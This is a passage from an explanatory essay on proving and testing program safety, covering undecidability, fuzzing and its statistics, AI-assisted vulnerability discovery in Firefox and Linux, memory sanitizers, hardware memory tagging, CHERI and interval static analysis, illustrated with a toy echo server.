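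With infinitely many claims, the conversion from verifier to analyser can fail. The paper's example uses the claims "this program halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each n, and an empty claim that is true of every program. A verifier can check each halting claim correctly by running the program for n steps, and it can always accept the empty claim. An analyser with the same power would have to return the exact number of steps if the program halts, and the empty claim if it never does. Such an analyser would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

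The paper proves this impossibility for one infinite collection of claims but states it for every such collection. The broader statement is false when, for example, all the claims in the collection mean the same thing. But one collection is enough to show that no general method turns verifiers into equally powerful analysers. In practice, a person may have to supply a bound that a tool can check but could not have found.

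### Finite memory and bounded inputs

These results assume a computer with unlimited memory, and Cuoq objects that real computers don't have it. A machine with n bits of storage can be in at most 2^n states. A checker could start from the initial state, work out which state follows each possible input, and repeat this for every new state until no more appear. This process would always end and would reveal every overflow the machine can reach, so the question is decidable in principle for any real machine.

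Kirner, Zimmermann and Richter, in *On Undecidability Results of Real Programming Languages*, also conclude that halting is decidable for a subset of C in which numbers and addresses have a fixed number of bits, even if procedures can call themselves to unlimited depth. They argue that developers of approximate analyses therefore cannot justify the approximation by appealing to undecidability, but they do not claim that anyone could carry out the calculation needed to decide halting.

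That is correct, but the number of states is nearly as good a justification. One gigabyte is eight billion bits, so it has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. (Cuoq gives this figure for a terabyte, which would have far more.) The echo server was checkable because of the argument about n and r, which would work just as well with unlimited memory. Undecidability also returns when a proof has to cover machines of every size. According to *Algorithmic Analysis of Array-Accessing Programs*, whether a program can reach a given state is undecidable in general, even if it uses just one array, when the array's length and values have no fixed limit.

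A tester can narrow the problem by asking only whether some input of at most n bits makes the program overflow within t steps. If n and t count towards the size of the question, this problem belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate whose length and checking time are polynomial in the size of the question. Here the certificate is an input that causes the overflow. The problem is also among the hardest in NP, because for any NP problem, a program can read a proposed solution and overflow exactly when the solution is correct. The opposite question, whether all such inputs are harmless, belongs to coNP, where the "no" answers have such certificates.

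Asking whether every program that is safe in this bounded sense has a short proof of safety is the same as asking whether NP equals coNP. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) lists the topic as open on 5 December 2026. If the classes are equal, some proof system has a short proof for every such program, though finding it might still be slow. If they differ, every proof system leaves some safe programs with only very long proofs, or none.

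A proof that they differ would also settle the better-known P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that the problem was still open, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Anthropic had published a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, the month before. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not carry over to P versus NP, since algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Fortnow believes P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. Basu and Sabin report that Scott Aaronson, another theorist, wrote in November that a proof felt close.

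Like Rice's theorem, the P versus NP question concerns the hardest cases. Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, existing solvers may work well on the problems people care about. If a solver completes a bounded check without finding an overflow, it proves that none exists within the bounds. Checking the echo server against the rule about old data for every sequence of up to ten packets would find the leak, which takes only two packets, but could not rule out a flaw that takes eleven.

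## What testing can say about flaws it did not find

Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, never their absence. This means that passing tests can't prove a program has no bugs, but a program that has passed a billion tests is surely still safer to rely on than one that has passed ten. How much safer depends on how the tests were chosen and whether the concern is accidental failure or deliberate attack.

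### How a fuzzer searches

Fuzzing means testing a program automatically on very many generated inputs. *The Fuzzing Hype-Train* describes it as a brute-force search through a set of states that is close to infinite for most programs. Blind guessing gets nowhere with a program that rejects nearly every malformed input at the door, so many fuzzers use coverage, a record of which parts of the code each run reached. Two popular ones, LibFuzzer and AFL, work roughly like this:

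1. The tester supplies a few sample inputs, known as seeds, such as small valid image files.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which branches the run took, and how often. (A branch is one of the ways a program can go at a decision such as an `if`.)
4. If the run took a new branch, or took an old one sufficiently more often than before, the fuzzer keeps the input as a new seed.
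5. If the program crashed or a sanitizer stopped it, the fuzzer saves the input as a witness.
6. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

Suppose a program goes wrong only when its input starts with four particular bytes, and it checks them one at a time. A random guess at all four succeeds on average once in 2^32 tries, or about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that changes one byte per test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first byte right, since it must pick the right one of four positions and the right one of 256 values. An input with the correct first byte takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further to find the second byte. If the fuzzer always works from the newest input it kept, it needs about 4,000 tries on average to get all four bytes. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes this as gradually reaching deeper into the code.

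But if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, an input with three right bytes takes the same branch as an input with none, so the fuzzer gets no feedback that the first is closer. White-box fuzzing avoids this by collecting the conditions along a path through the program and giving them to a constraint solver, which can work out the four bytes directly.

### Why full coverage still misses flaws

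Coverage can usefully guide a search for flaws, but it is a poor measure of which flaws the search has ruled out. The original echo server has four lines and no branches, so one harmless packet achieves 100% line and branch coverage without revealing either flaw. The later version, with the faulty check n ≤ r − 1, needs only three packets for full coverage, one that passes both checks and two that each fail a different check. None of the three has to be the empty packet that causes the leak.

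Branches also combine, so thirty independent `if` statements in a row have about a billion paths, even though two tests can cover all 60 branch outcomes. Testing every path once would still try only one set of values on each. Momot (2025), in *Escaping Cantor's Find-Fix Cycle*, goes further and tells software testers that line coverage does not correlate at all with a test's usefulness. That seems too strong, because a test can't expose a flaw in code it never runs.

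In 2026, Mozilla fixed a flaw in its Firefox web browser that depended on the number of rows in a table. A web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows, and a special setting for how far a cell extends, could overflow a 16-bit number in the layout code. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), fuzzers missed the flaw for years even though the test case is extremely small. A likely reason is that the 60,000th row takes the same branches as earlier rows, so a fuzzer that rewards new branches does not reward adding it. AFL, for instance, also counts how many times a run takes each branch, but it groups the counts into eight ranges, the highest of which is "128 or more".

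### What a long run of clean tests shows

Suppose that each test is an independent random draw from the inputs a program will meet in use, and that a fraction p of those inputs make it fail. The chance that N tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

After 100 million test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100 million. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty. This bound is useful to an engineer who worries about accidents.

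The bound is much less useful to a defender, because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose only one 32-bit value triggers a flaw. Its failure rate under uniformly random inputs is 1/2^32, about 130 times lower than the bound of 3 in 100 million. The chance that 100 million random tries all miss it is (1 − 1/2^32)^100,000,000, or about 98%. But anyone who reads the code that checks for that value can make the program fail every time.

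Even when inputs are random, a program's failure rate depends on how they are chosen, and the tester's method need not resemble anyone else's. If a tester of the echo server picks a packet length at random from 0 to 256 bytes and then fills in random bytes, the empty packet comes up about once in 257 tests. If every possible packet is equally likely instead, nearly all of them are 256 bytes long, and the empty packet comes up about once in 2^2048 tests.

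### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester sees more than passes and failures. Some behaviours turn up in every run, and others have turned up only once, which suggests that more are waiting. Ecologists face the same problem when they catalogue the species in a forest, and Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, use a model that borrows their word. A species is any kind of behaviour the tester can tell apart, such as taking a particular branch. If a random test shows species i with probability pᵢ, then n tests are expected to show

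S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

species in all. The next test adds Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ to this on average. When each test shows exactly one species, that sum is also the expected chance that the next test shows something new.

The tester doesn't know any of the pᵢ, but can still estimate the chance that the next test shows a new species, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of species that have appeared exactly once in n tests, divided by n. On average it equals Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance of a new species on the nth test, one before the test being predicted. If 100 million tests have shown 50 species exactly once, the estimated chance is 50 in 100 million, or 1 in 2 million.

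Böhme has used this to estimate residual risk, the chance that a testing campaign that has found no errors so far would find one on its next test. A first error would be a new behaviour, so the chance of finding one cannot exceed the chance of finding any new behaviour. This bound is often loose, since most new behaviour is harmless, but testers can also use it to judge whether the campaign is still finding anything new.

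Both calculations assume that tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is not true of coverage-guided fuzzers. In the four-byte example, no single-byte change to a seed with four wrong bytes can reach the flaw. Once the fuzzer has an input with three bytes right, each test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. An estimate that averages over the whole campaign gives too much weight to the early tests, when the flaw was out of reach. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. The paper finds that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk, so an engineer who trusts them may stop orders of magnitude too early, and it proposes estimators that correct for the bias.

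Even a corrected estimate describes only what this fuzzer would find next. The flaw behind the 32-bit comparison adds 1 in 4.3 billion to the risk under uniformly random testing, but that figure is useless for judging what an attacker can do.

### What the next flaw costs

A tester who has stopped finding anything can buy more computers. Böhme and Falk examined how much this helps, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer in six-hour runs, four on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and twenty on each of 25 programs with a known vulnerability. They also ran AFL on six larger programs, for 90 days on the XML library libxml2 and for four days on each of the other five.

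They simulated the larger fleets of machines by dividing the time stamps in their data, so that a flaw found after eight minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on eight. This assumes that machines share every discovery without any overhead, which makes the results optimistic.

Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same flaws. On the programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each further flaw found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, often by about two. A straight line relating extra vulnerabilities to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. In the paper's hypothetical example, Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and has stopped finding anything new. It moves to 2.5 million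 machines, finds five more critical flaws in a month and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five.

The formula for S(n) helps to explain this. A flaw that one test in a million triggers will almost certainly stay hidden for the first ten thousand tests and almost certainly appear within ten million. A campaign of n tests therefore finds most of the flaws with probabilities well above 1/n and few of those well below it. If each tenfold range of probability contains the same number of flaws, each doubling of n finds the same number of new ones. The mathematics does not require this distribution, and the "law" is an observation about the programs in the sample.

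The pattern also had exceptions. For Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, by one measure. For libxml2, coverage suddenly began to rise faster. The 90-day run, equivalent to 2,880 machines for 45 minutes, had two phases, each with its own steady rate. Someone who had seen only the first phase would have predicted the second incorrectly.

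### Whether the supply runs out

If finding and fixing flaws were depleting a fixed supply, reports about otherwise unchanged software should become rarer over the years. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for such a decline in public vulnerability records and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. He therefore doubted that finding and disclosing flaws was worthwhile.

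Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a more hopeful answer from a better-controlled case in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and worked out when each of 140 reported vulnerabilities had entered the code. Of these, 62% were already there when the study period began. It took more than two and a half years for people to report half of those older flaws, but the rate at which they were reported fell significantly. Separating old flaws from new ones was important because a growing program can produce a steady stream of reports even while its old code improves.

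A falling rate may still mean only that people have found what their methods can find. Firefox gives some idea of how many more flaws a new method can find. In 2025 its developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, including 271 found in a first evaluation of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

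Many of these flaws were old, and some were in code that people had already searched hard. One had been in the code for a form element for 15 years, and another, in a component that transforms XML documents, was 20 years old. A third was in part of the JavaScript engine that both Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. Mozilla had the models write and run a test case for each suspected flaw. This filtered out the plausible but false reports that had made earlier AI audits impractical, and left flaws that a test had demonstrated.

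Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, but it bases that rating on symptoms such as a read outside an array, and usually doesn't check whether anyone could exploit the flaw. An attacker would also generally need to chain several flaws together, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. Some of the reported flaws help only an attacker who has already taken over that process.

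Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* draws the optimistic conclusion that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. It argues that attackers have always profited from flaws that people could find and machines could not. It says Mythos Preview found every category of flaw that human experts find, and nothing that an elite expert could not have found. If machines can now find every flaw that people can, attackers lose an advantage.

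The results on cost partly support this. An attacker who uses the same model as the defender, on a similar budget, will mostly rediscover flaws that the defender has already fixed. A better model is more likely to find new ones. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model trained for security work had found more flaws, which Mozilla also rated high severity. Some may be in code written since April, so Mythos Preview did not necessarily miss all 81. Mozilla had written in May that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

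Counts of published vulnerabilities would be a poor way to follow the trend. Mozilla used to group the flaws it found itself, so three CVE identifiers covered 316 bugs in the April release. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw it finds. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that vendors don't have to assign identifiers to flaws they discover internally. Repeating Rescorla's study on such records would show a jump caused partly by the change in how flaws are reported.

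Momot takes the opposite view from Mozilla, quoting Jonathan Spring's statement in a 2023 paper that "there will always be more vulnerabilities in a given piece of software". Momot suggests in the slides that the number could be infinite and connects this with the undecidability of program properties, but undecidability doesn't imply it. Infinitely many inputs can trigger one flaw, and one changed line can remove it for all of them, as the echo server's length check did. For a fixed program and a fixed set of requirements, Mozilla's "finite" is more plausible. But a browser gets new code every few weeks, which can bring new flaws.

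### When a stronger searcher finds nothing

A failed search is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the searcher was to succeed. Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that its program has an exploitable flaw. It brings in a searcher that finds such a flaw, if there is one, with probability q. If the search fails, the chance that a flaw is there becomes

0.9(1 − q) / [0.9(1 − q) + 0.1].

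With 100 million random tries against a flaw behind a 32-bit comparison, q is about 0.02, and the team's 90% estimate barely changes. With q = 0.8 it falls to 64%, and with q = 0.99 to 8%. A clean result would be strong evidence against a flaw if the team knew that the search was very likely to find one.

But people can measure q only on flaws that somebody has found. A recent comparison on the Linux kernel gives a sense of the error this can cause. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one run of an automated pipeline confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. With the same research setup, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for 166, according to *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

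Even if all 166 were among the 948, the earlier model exploited less than 18% of the flaws that the later one did. A team that had fixed everything the earlier model exploited would have left at least 782 of the 948 unfixed. Nobody could have calculated that before the later model ran, and nobody can yet calculate how many flaws the later model failed to exploit.

In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme hopes that defences will converge on a point where nobody can find a counterexample at reasonable cost. At $1,280 per flaw, a reasonable budget buys far more than it did a year earlier, so a program that had reached that point in 2025 may no longer be there, even if its code has not changed. A report that a search found no flaws should therefore give the searcher, the budget and the date. It should also describe what the searcher tried, because a model that never examined the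 sandbox has produced no evidence about it.

The logs of Mozilla's search contain one kind of failure that depends much less on the searcher's skill. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the design to freeze prototypes in the privileged process by default, rather than fixing each escape separately. In 2026, it watched the models try this route repeatedly without success. A stronger model could still find a gap in the freeze or another way out. But if the freeze works as intended, tampering with a frozen prototype fails for every input, including those that no model has tried.

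## Sanitizers and what a clean run shows

A fuzzer can run an input that triggers a flaw and still miss the flaw. It saves an input only if there is a signal that the run went wrong, which testers call an oracle. The simplest oracle is a crash, but many memory errors in C and C++ don't cause one. The operating system stops a program that tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, but a stray write often lands on the program's own data, and the program keeps running.

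Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, measured how poorly crashes reveal memory errors. They generated 232 small C programs, each with one deliberate memory error, and ran them on Linux without extra checks. Only 24 crashed. In another 42, the memory layout made the error impossible, and in the remaining 166, the error took effect and nothing stopped it.

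The echo server's overlong copy can be just as quiet, if the stray bytes land on memory that nothing else uses.

### How AddressSanitizer checks an access

A sanitizer is a stricter oracle. The most widely used one is AddressSanitizer, or ASan, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) introduced in a paper of the same name. It consists of extra code that the compiler inserts and a library that replaces the usual memory allocator. It works like this:

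1. ASan reserves a region called shadow memory, in which one byte describes each eight bytes of the program's memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight, a number k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k, and a negative number means that it may use none.
2. ASan leaves gaps between arrays and other objects. It marks these gaps, called red zones, as forbidden in the shadow memory.
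3. When the program frees a piece of memory, ASan marks it as forbidden and keeps it in quarantine for a while before the program can reuse it.
4. Before each read or write, the inserted code divides the address by eight and adds a fixed number to find the shadow byte. If the shadow byte forbids the access, ASan prints a report and stops the program.

In the original echo server, `out` has 64 bytes, so eight shadow bytes, all 0, describe it. The tester's packet specifies a copy of 100 bytes. The 65th would go into `out[64]`, the first byte of a red zone, so ASan reports flaw 1. The sample reports in Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) list function calls with their line numbers, which usually show a programmer where the mistake is.

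Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% with ASan, and had already used it to find more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. ASan needs about 3.4 times as much memory, according to *MallocSan* (2026). Testers can usually accept this overhead, but few operators would accept it on every server.

### The other sanitizers and flaw 2

Three other sanitizers detect different errors. MemorySanitizer (MSan) tracks whether the program has set each bit of memory and reports when the program uses a bit it hasn't set. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) reports operations whose results the C and C++ standards don't define, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type. ThreadSanitizer (TSan) reports data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes.

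None of the four sanitizers reports flaw 2, the leak of old data. After the first patch, the server never reads or writes outside its arrays, so ASan reports nothing. The first client's packet filled the bytes that leak, so MSan counts them as initialised. The server does no undefined arithmetic and runs in a single thread, so UBSan and TSan report nothing either.

If the programmer allocates `in` with `malloc`, which leaves the contents of new memory undefined, MSan reports an error when a freshly started server receives the one-byte packet. But once a client has filled the buffer, MSan reports nothing for the same packet, even though there is now private data to leak.

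A programmer can fix this by using an MSan function to mark all of `in` as uninitialised after each reply. MSan would then report flaw 2, but only because the programmer had already thought of the rule that the flaw breaks.

With its default settings, UBSan also misses the faulty length check, n ≤ r − 1. C defines what happens when subtracting unsigned numbers would give a result below zero, so the calculation is legal even though it isn't what the programmer meant. Clang, a widely used C compiler, has an optional check for such subtractions.

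### Errors the tools should catch but miss

ASan also misses many errors of the kind it looks for. Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon (2026) explain in *PTSan* that ASan checks whether an address is valid, not whether the pointer is allowed to access it. ASan therefore misses a bad access that lands in another valid object.

Davis and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-57807, a critical flaw in the image library ImageMagick. A program could move its writing position far beyond the end of a buffer. The next write enlarged the buffer by only the length of the new data, then wrote at that position even if the buffer still didn't reach it. An attacker who controlled the position could jump over the red zone and write into another object. Their exploit did this, and after modest tuning it also worked in a program compiled with ASan, which did not report the corrupting write.

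An overflow can also stay within one object. Suppose the programmer keeps `out` in a structure, with 200 bytes of settings directly after it. ASan puts no red zones between the fields of a structure, because they would change a layout the program may rely on. The overlong copy would overwrite the settings, and ASan would not report it.

Quarantine has a similar gap. When it ends, the allocator can reuse the memory for a new object, and an old pointer to that memory then points to a valid address again.

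The table shows how these gaps affect the results on Vintila and colleagues' 232 programs. It compares ASan with the revised SoftBound+CETS, a sanitizer that stores the permitted bounds with each pointer and checks whether the pointer's object still exists. The figures include errors that the memory layout made impossible.

| Kind of error | Programs | Stopped with no sanitizer | Stopped with ASan | Stopped with SoftBound+CETS |
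|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running past the edge of an object or field | 90 | 36 | 70 | 84 |
| Jumping to another object or field | 72 | 18 | 18 | 66 |
| Treating an object as a larger type | 30 | 12 | 18 | 28 |
| Using memory after its lifetime ends | 16 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Freeing memory twice | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Freeing an invalid pointer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

ASan did no better than an ordinary system against jumps. It caught all eight uses of freed memory when the program had not yet reused that memory, but none of the eight when it had. The programs cover combinations of errors systematically and are not a sample of real bugs, so the table does not show what share of real errors ASan misses. But the programs are very simple, and if ASan misses an error in ten lines of code, it will probably miss the same error in a large program such as a browser.

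Checking pointers is more thorough but has been slow. Davis and colleagues cite a slowdown of 161% for SoftBound+CETS. Their own tool, PTSan, stores an object's number in the unused top 16 bits of each pointer and uses it to look up the object's bounds in a table. PTSan slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 57% and used only 1.4% more memory. It also caught the ImageMagick write. But it can fully protect only about 65,000 objects at a time, and it doesn't separate the fields within an object.

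Every sanitizer also depends on the compiler having inserted its checks. ASan can run with a library compiled without them, but it then usually misses bad accesses in the library's own code. *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, notes that MSan raises false alarms unless the whole program has the checks, because it doesn't track values written by code that lacks them.

Sanitizers also have bugs. *UBfuzz* (2024) found that 66% of the bug reports it examined concerned false alarms. Users easily notice a false alarm, but few report missed errors because the sanitizer gives no warning when it misses one. The paper includes a short piece of code with a memory error that the ASan in GCC, another major compiler, fails to report.

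An ASan report is strong evidence of a flaw, because it comes with a witness and identifies a particular access, and false alarms are rare. None of the sanitizers that Vintila and colleagues tested raised a false alarm on the corrected versions of their programs. A run without a report shows only that the instrumented code made no access in that run that ASan could recognise as invalid. A statistical upper bound from clean fuzzing tests under ASan therefore covers only errors that ASan would report, and not leaks like flaw 2.

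### Stopping errors in production

Developers can also leave some checks on in the software they release. The checks then apply to an attacker's input as well as a tester's, so nobody has to guess that input in advance. The flaw remains, and an attacker can still use it to stop the program, which may break a requirement that the service stay available. But for most programs, stopping does less harm than letting an attacker take control.

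Hardened allocators add the least overhead of these defences. They arrange memory so that errors are harder to exploit, for example by putting an inaccessible page next to a large object. Scudo, the allocator in Android, has stopped a real overflow this way. In Vintila and colleagues' tests, it caught every double or invalid free, but none of the 16 uses of expired memory and almost no additional overflows. The tests were a somewhat unfair measure of Scudo, because it relies partly on attackers not knowing where objects are, and the test programs always have the locations.

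Memory tagging checks memory accesses in hardware. Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), gives each 16 bytes of memory a tag from 0 to 15 and stores a matching tag in the unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two at every access. If the tags are random, an access through a pointer to the wrong object has a 15 in 16 chance of being stopped. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) ran each of their test errors 200 times. MTE caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses and 88% of uses of freed memory.

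How well memory tagging protects a program depends on how many times an attacker can try. If a server restarts after every crash and picks new tags, an attacker needs 16 attempts on average to get one bad access through. An attack that needs three such accesses with independent tags succeeds once in 4,096 attempts. Noh, Wang and colleagues argue in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) that tagging still hurts spyware makers, because each failed attempt crashes the target and may reveal a flaw worth millions of dollars. But an attacker who can learn the tags, for instance by measuring timing, doesn't have to guess.

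Some allocators always give neighbouring objects different tags, so MTE is certain to detect an overflow into the next object. MTE would catch flaw 1 if `out` came from such an allocator. If `out` is a global or local variable, MTE misses the overflow on an ordinary Linux server, because only Android's tools currently tag such variables.

The slowdown varies greatly with the chip. Noh and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 2% on Apple's M5 and 3% on the AmpereOne server processor. On the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone, an older set of benchmarks slowed by 56% on average, and one program took 6.64 times as long. These figures are for the synchronous mode, which stops a bad access before it takes effect. An asynchronous mode is usually faster, but it reports the error only later, typically when the program next calls the operating system.

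Apple uses only the synchronous mode because the delay in asynchronous mode would give attackers time to act. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system, introduced with the iPhone 17, that combines tagging with allocators that separate different types of object. It protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple's own attack team could not rebuild any of the earlier exploit chains they tried against it, though Apple acknowledges that overflows within one allocation can survive. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Mac with this protection switched on. With help from Mythos Preview, Calif's researchers went from finding the bugs to a working exploit in six days.

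With CHERI, a processor design so far available only on research hardware, catching an out-of-bounds access does not depend on chance. CHERI replaces each 64-bit address with a 128-bit capability, which also contains the bounds and permissions of the memory it refers to. Code can narrow a capability but never widen it, and overwriting one with ordinary data makes it invalid. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access in Meignan--Masson and colleagues' tests, including those on global and local variables. By default, though, it does not detect an overflow from one field of an object into another.

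Handling freed memory takes more work. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a scheme that quarantines a freed block, then sweeps through the registers and the rest of memory, invalidating every capability that refers to the block. The program can reuse the block only after the sweep, when no old pointer to it works. ASan, by contrast, can release memory from quarantine while old pointers to it remain.

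Meignan--Masson and colleagues found that CHERI slowed the database Redis by 5% and LevelDB by about 50%, and increased memory use by up to 66%. They could not port MySQL to CHERI because MySQL needs OpenSSL, which had no suitable version. MTE slowed most of the databases by less than 10%.

Fil-C, a C and C++ compiler by Filip Pizlo, offers similar protection on ordinary processors. For each pointer, it keeps a hidden capability that the program cannot alter. A garbage collector reuses freed memory only when no pointers to it remain, so any use of freed memory stops the program, according to Fil-C's documentation. Alden (2025), in *Fil-C*, cites the documentation's figure of a typical slowdown of about four times, but noticed no delay when using a Bash shell compiled with Fil-C. Developers must recompile every library the program uses. The guarantee also depends on Fil-C's runtime and on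 the kernel, which still needs an ordinary compiler.

None of these defences stops flaw 2. Meignan--Masson and colleagues note that neither MTE nor CHERI detects reads of uninitialised memory, so a new allocation can expose its previous owner's data unless the allocator clears it. Clearing memory at allocation would not help the echo server, because it reuses the same `in` buffer for every client. The programmer would have to clear the buffer between packets or add the missing length check.

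## Static analysis and type systems that exclude a class of flaws

A sanitizer checks a memory access only when a run reaches it. A static analyser works without running the program, and it can cover every input at once with a method called abstract interpretation. For a variable n, it computes a set that contains every value n can have in any run. The simplest such set is an interval, defined by its lowest and highest values.

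### Interval analysis of the echo server

An interval analyser goes through the code in order and updates an interval for each variable. On the original echo server it works like this:

1. The line `n = in[0]` stores one byte in n. The analyser assumes nothing about what clients send, so n lies in [0, 255].
2. The copy reads `in[1]` to `in[n]`. The last index is at most 255, and `in` ends at `in[255]`, so every read is in bounds.
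3. The copy writes `out[0]` to `out[n − 1]`. The last index may be as high as 254, but `out` ends at `out[63]`, so the analyser raises an alarm.

Once the programmer adds a check that rejects any packet with n above 64, only values in [0, 64] reach the copy. The last write is then at `out[63]` or earlier, and the alarm disappears. The analysis has excluded flaw 1 for every packet and every sequence of packets, using only a few comparisons.

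The conclusion is reliable because each step produces an interval that contains every result the operation can give for values in the previous interval. For example, if n lies in [2, 6], then n + 10 lies in [12, 16]. An analysis built from such steps never overlooks a value that can occur, so it never misses an overflow. The intervals may also include values that cannot occur, and these cause false alarms.

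Analysers handle loops with a step called widening. If the server copies byte by byte with a counter i, the analyser finds the interval [0, 0] for i on the first pass, [0, 1] on the second, and so on. For a loop without a fixed limit, these passes would never end. After a few of them, the analyser therefore widens the interval by raising the growing bound to the largest possible value. The loop condition, i < n, then brings the interval back to [0, 63] inside the loop. Widening ensures that the analysis always finishes, and the analysis stays sound because widening can only make an interval too large.

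A false alarm is easy to produce. Suppose the programmer stores the result of the check in a variable first:

```
ok = (n <= 64)
if ok: copy n bytes
```

This program is safe, but an analyser that uses plain intervals records only that `ok` is 0 or 1 and that `n` lies in [0, 255]. The test narrows `ok` to 1 but does not narrow `n`, so the analyser still raises a false alarm. To avoid it, the analyser has to record how the two variables are related, which takes more time and memory.

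To exclude flaw 2, the analyser also needs such a relation, and somebody must first give it the rule that n + 1 ≤ r when the copy starts. Interval analysis correctly raises an alarm for the server that lacks this check. It also raises a false alarm after the programmer adds the check, because n in [0, 64] and r in [1, 256] still allow n = 64 with r = 1. Octagons, a more detailed abstraction, keep bounds on sums and differences of two variables. An analyser that uses them records n − r ≤ −1 and confirms the rule.

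Linux uses interval analysis to decide which eBPF programs to load. These are small programs from users that run inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes problems that a loss of precision can cause there. For each register, the kernel's verifier keeps four intervals and a pattern of known bits. If an interval allows 0 to 15 but the bits allow only 15, a branch that requires a value of at most 10 shrinks the interval to [0, 10]. No number then fits both the interval and the bits, so the branch can never run.

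Older versions of the verifier combined the two into the impossible interval [15, 10], reset the register to "any value" and kept analysing dead code, which could make them reject a safe program. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid programs from the networking tool Cilium after a reboot, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues add a check that detects such contradictions and stops analysing the branch, with an average overhead of 1.48% in their tests.

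### From flight software to everyday analysers

According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the sound analyser Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero or accesses outside arrays. It analysed the 132,000 lines of C in 1 hour and 20 minutes and raised no false alarms. Avoiding false alarms was essential, because a false alarm on even 1% of 100,000 operations would leave engineers with 1,000 alarms to examine.

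In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how they reached zero alarms on another Airbus program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms. Some came from a piece of code whose ranges grew enormously because the analyser widened too often. Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. Many of these concerned a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The analyser had not preserved the information that the entries were neighbours. When the engineers made it treat each position in the table separately, only 11 alarms remained.

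At least one of the 11 was real. The code checked that two inputs were each at least 25, then divided by their sum. But both were volatile, meaning the hardware could change them at any moment, including between the check and the division. A tester would have had to change the inputs between those two steps to see the error.

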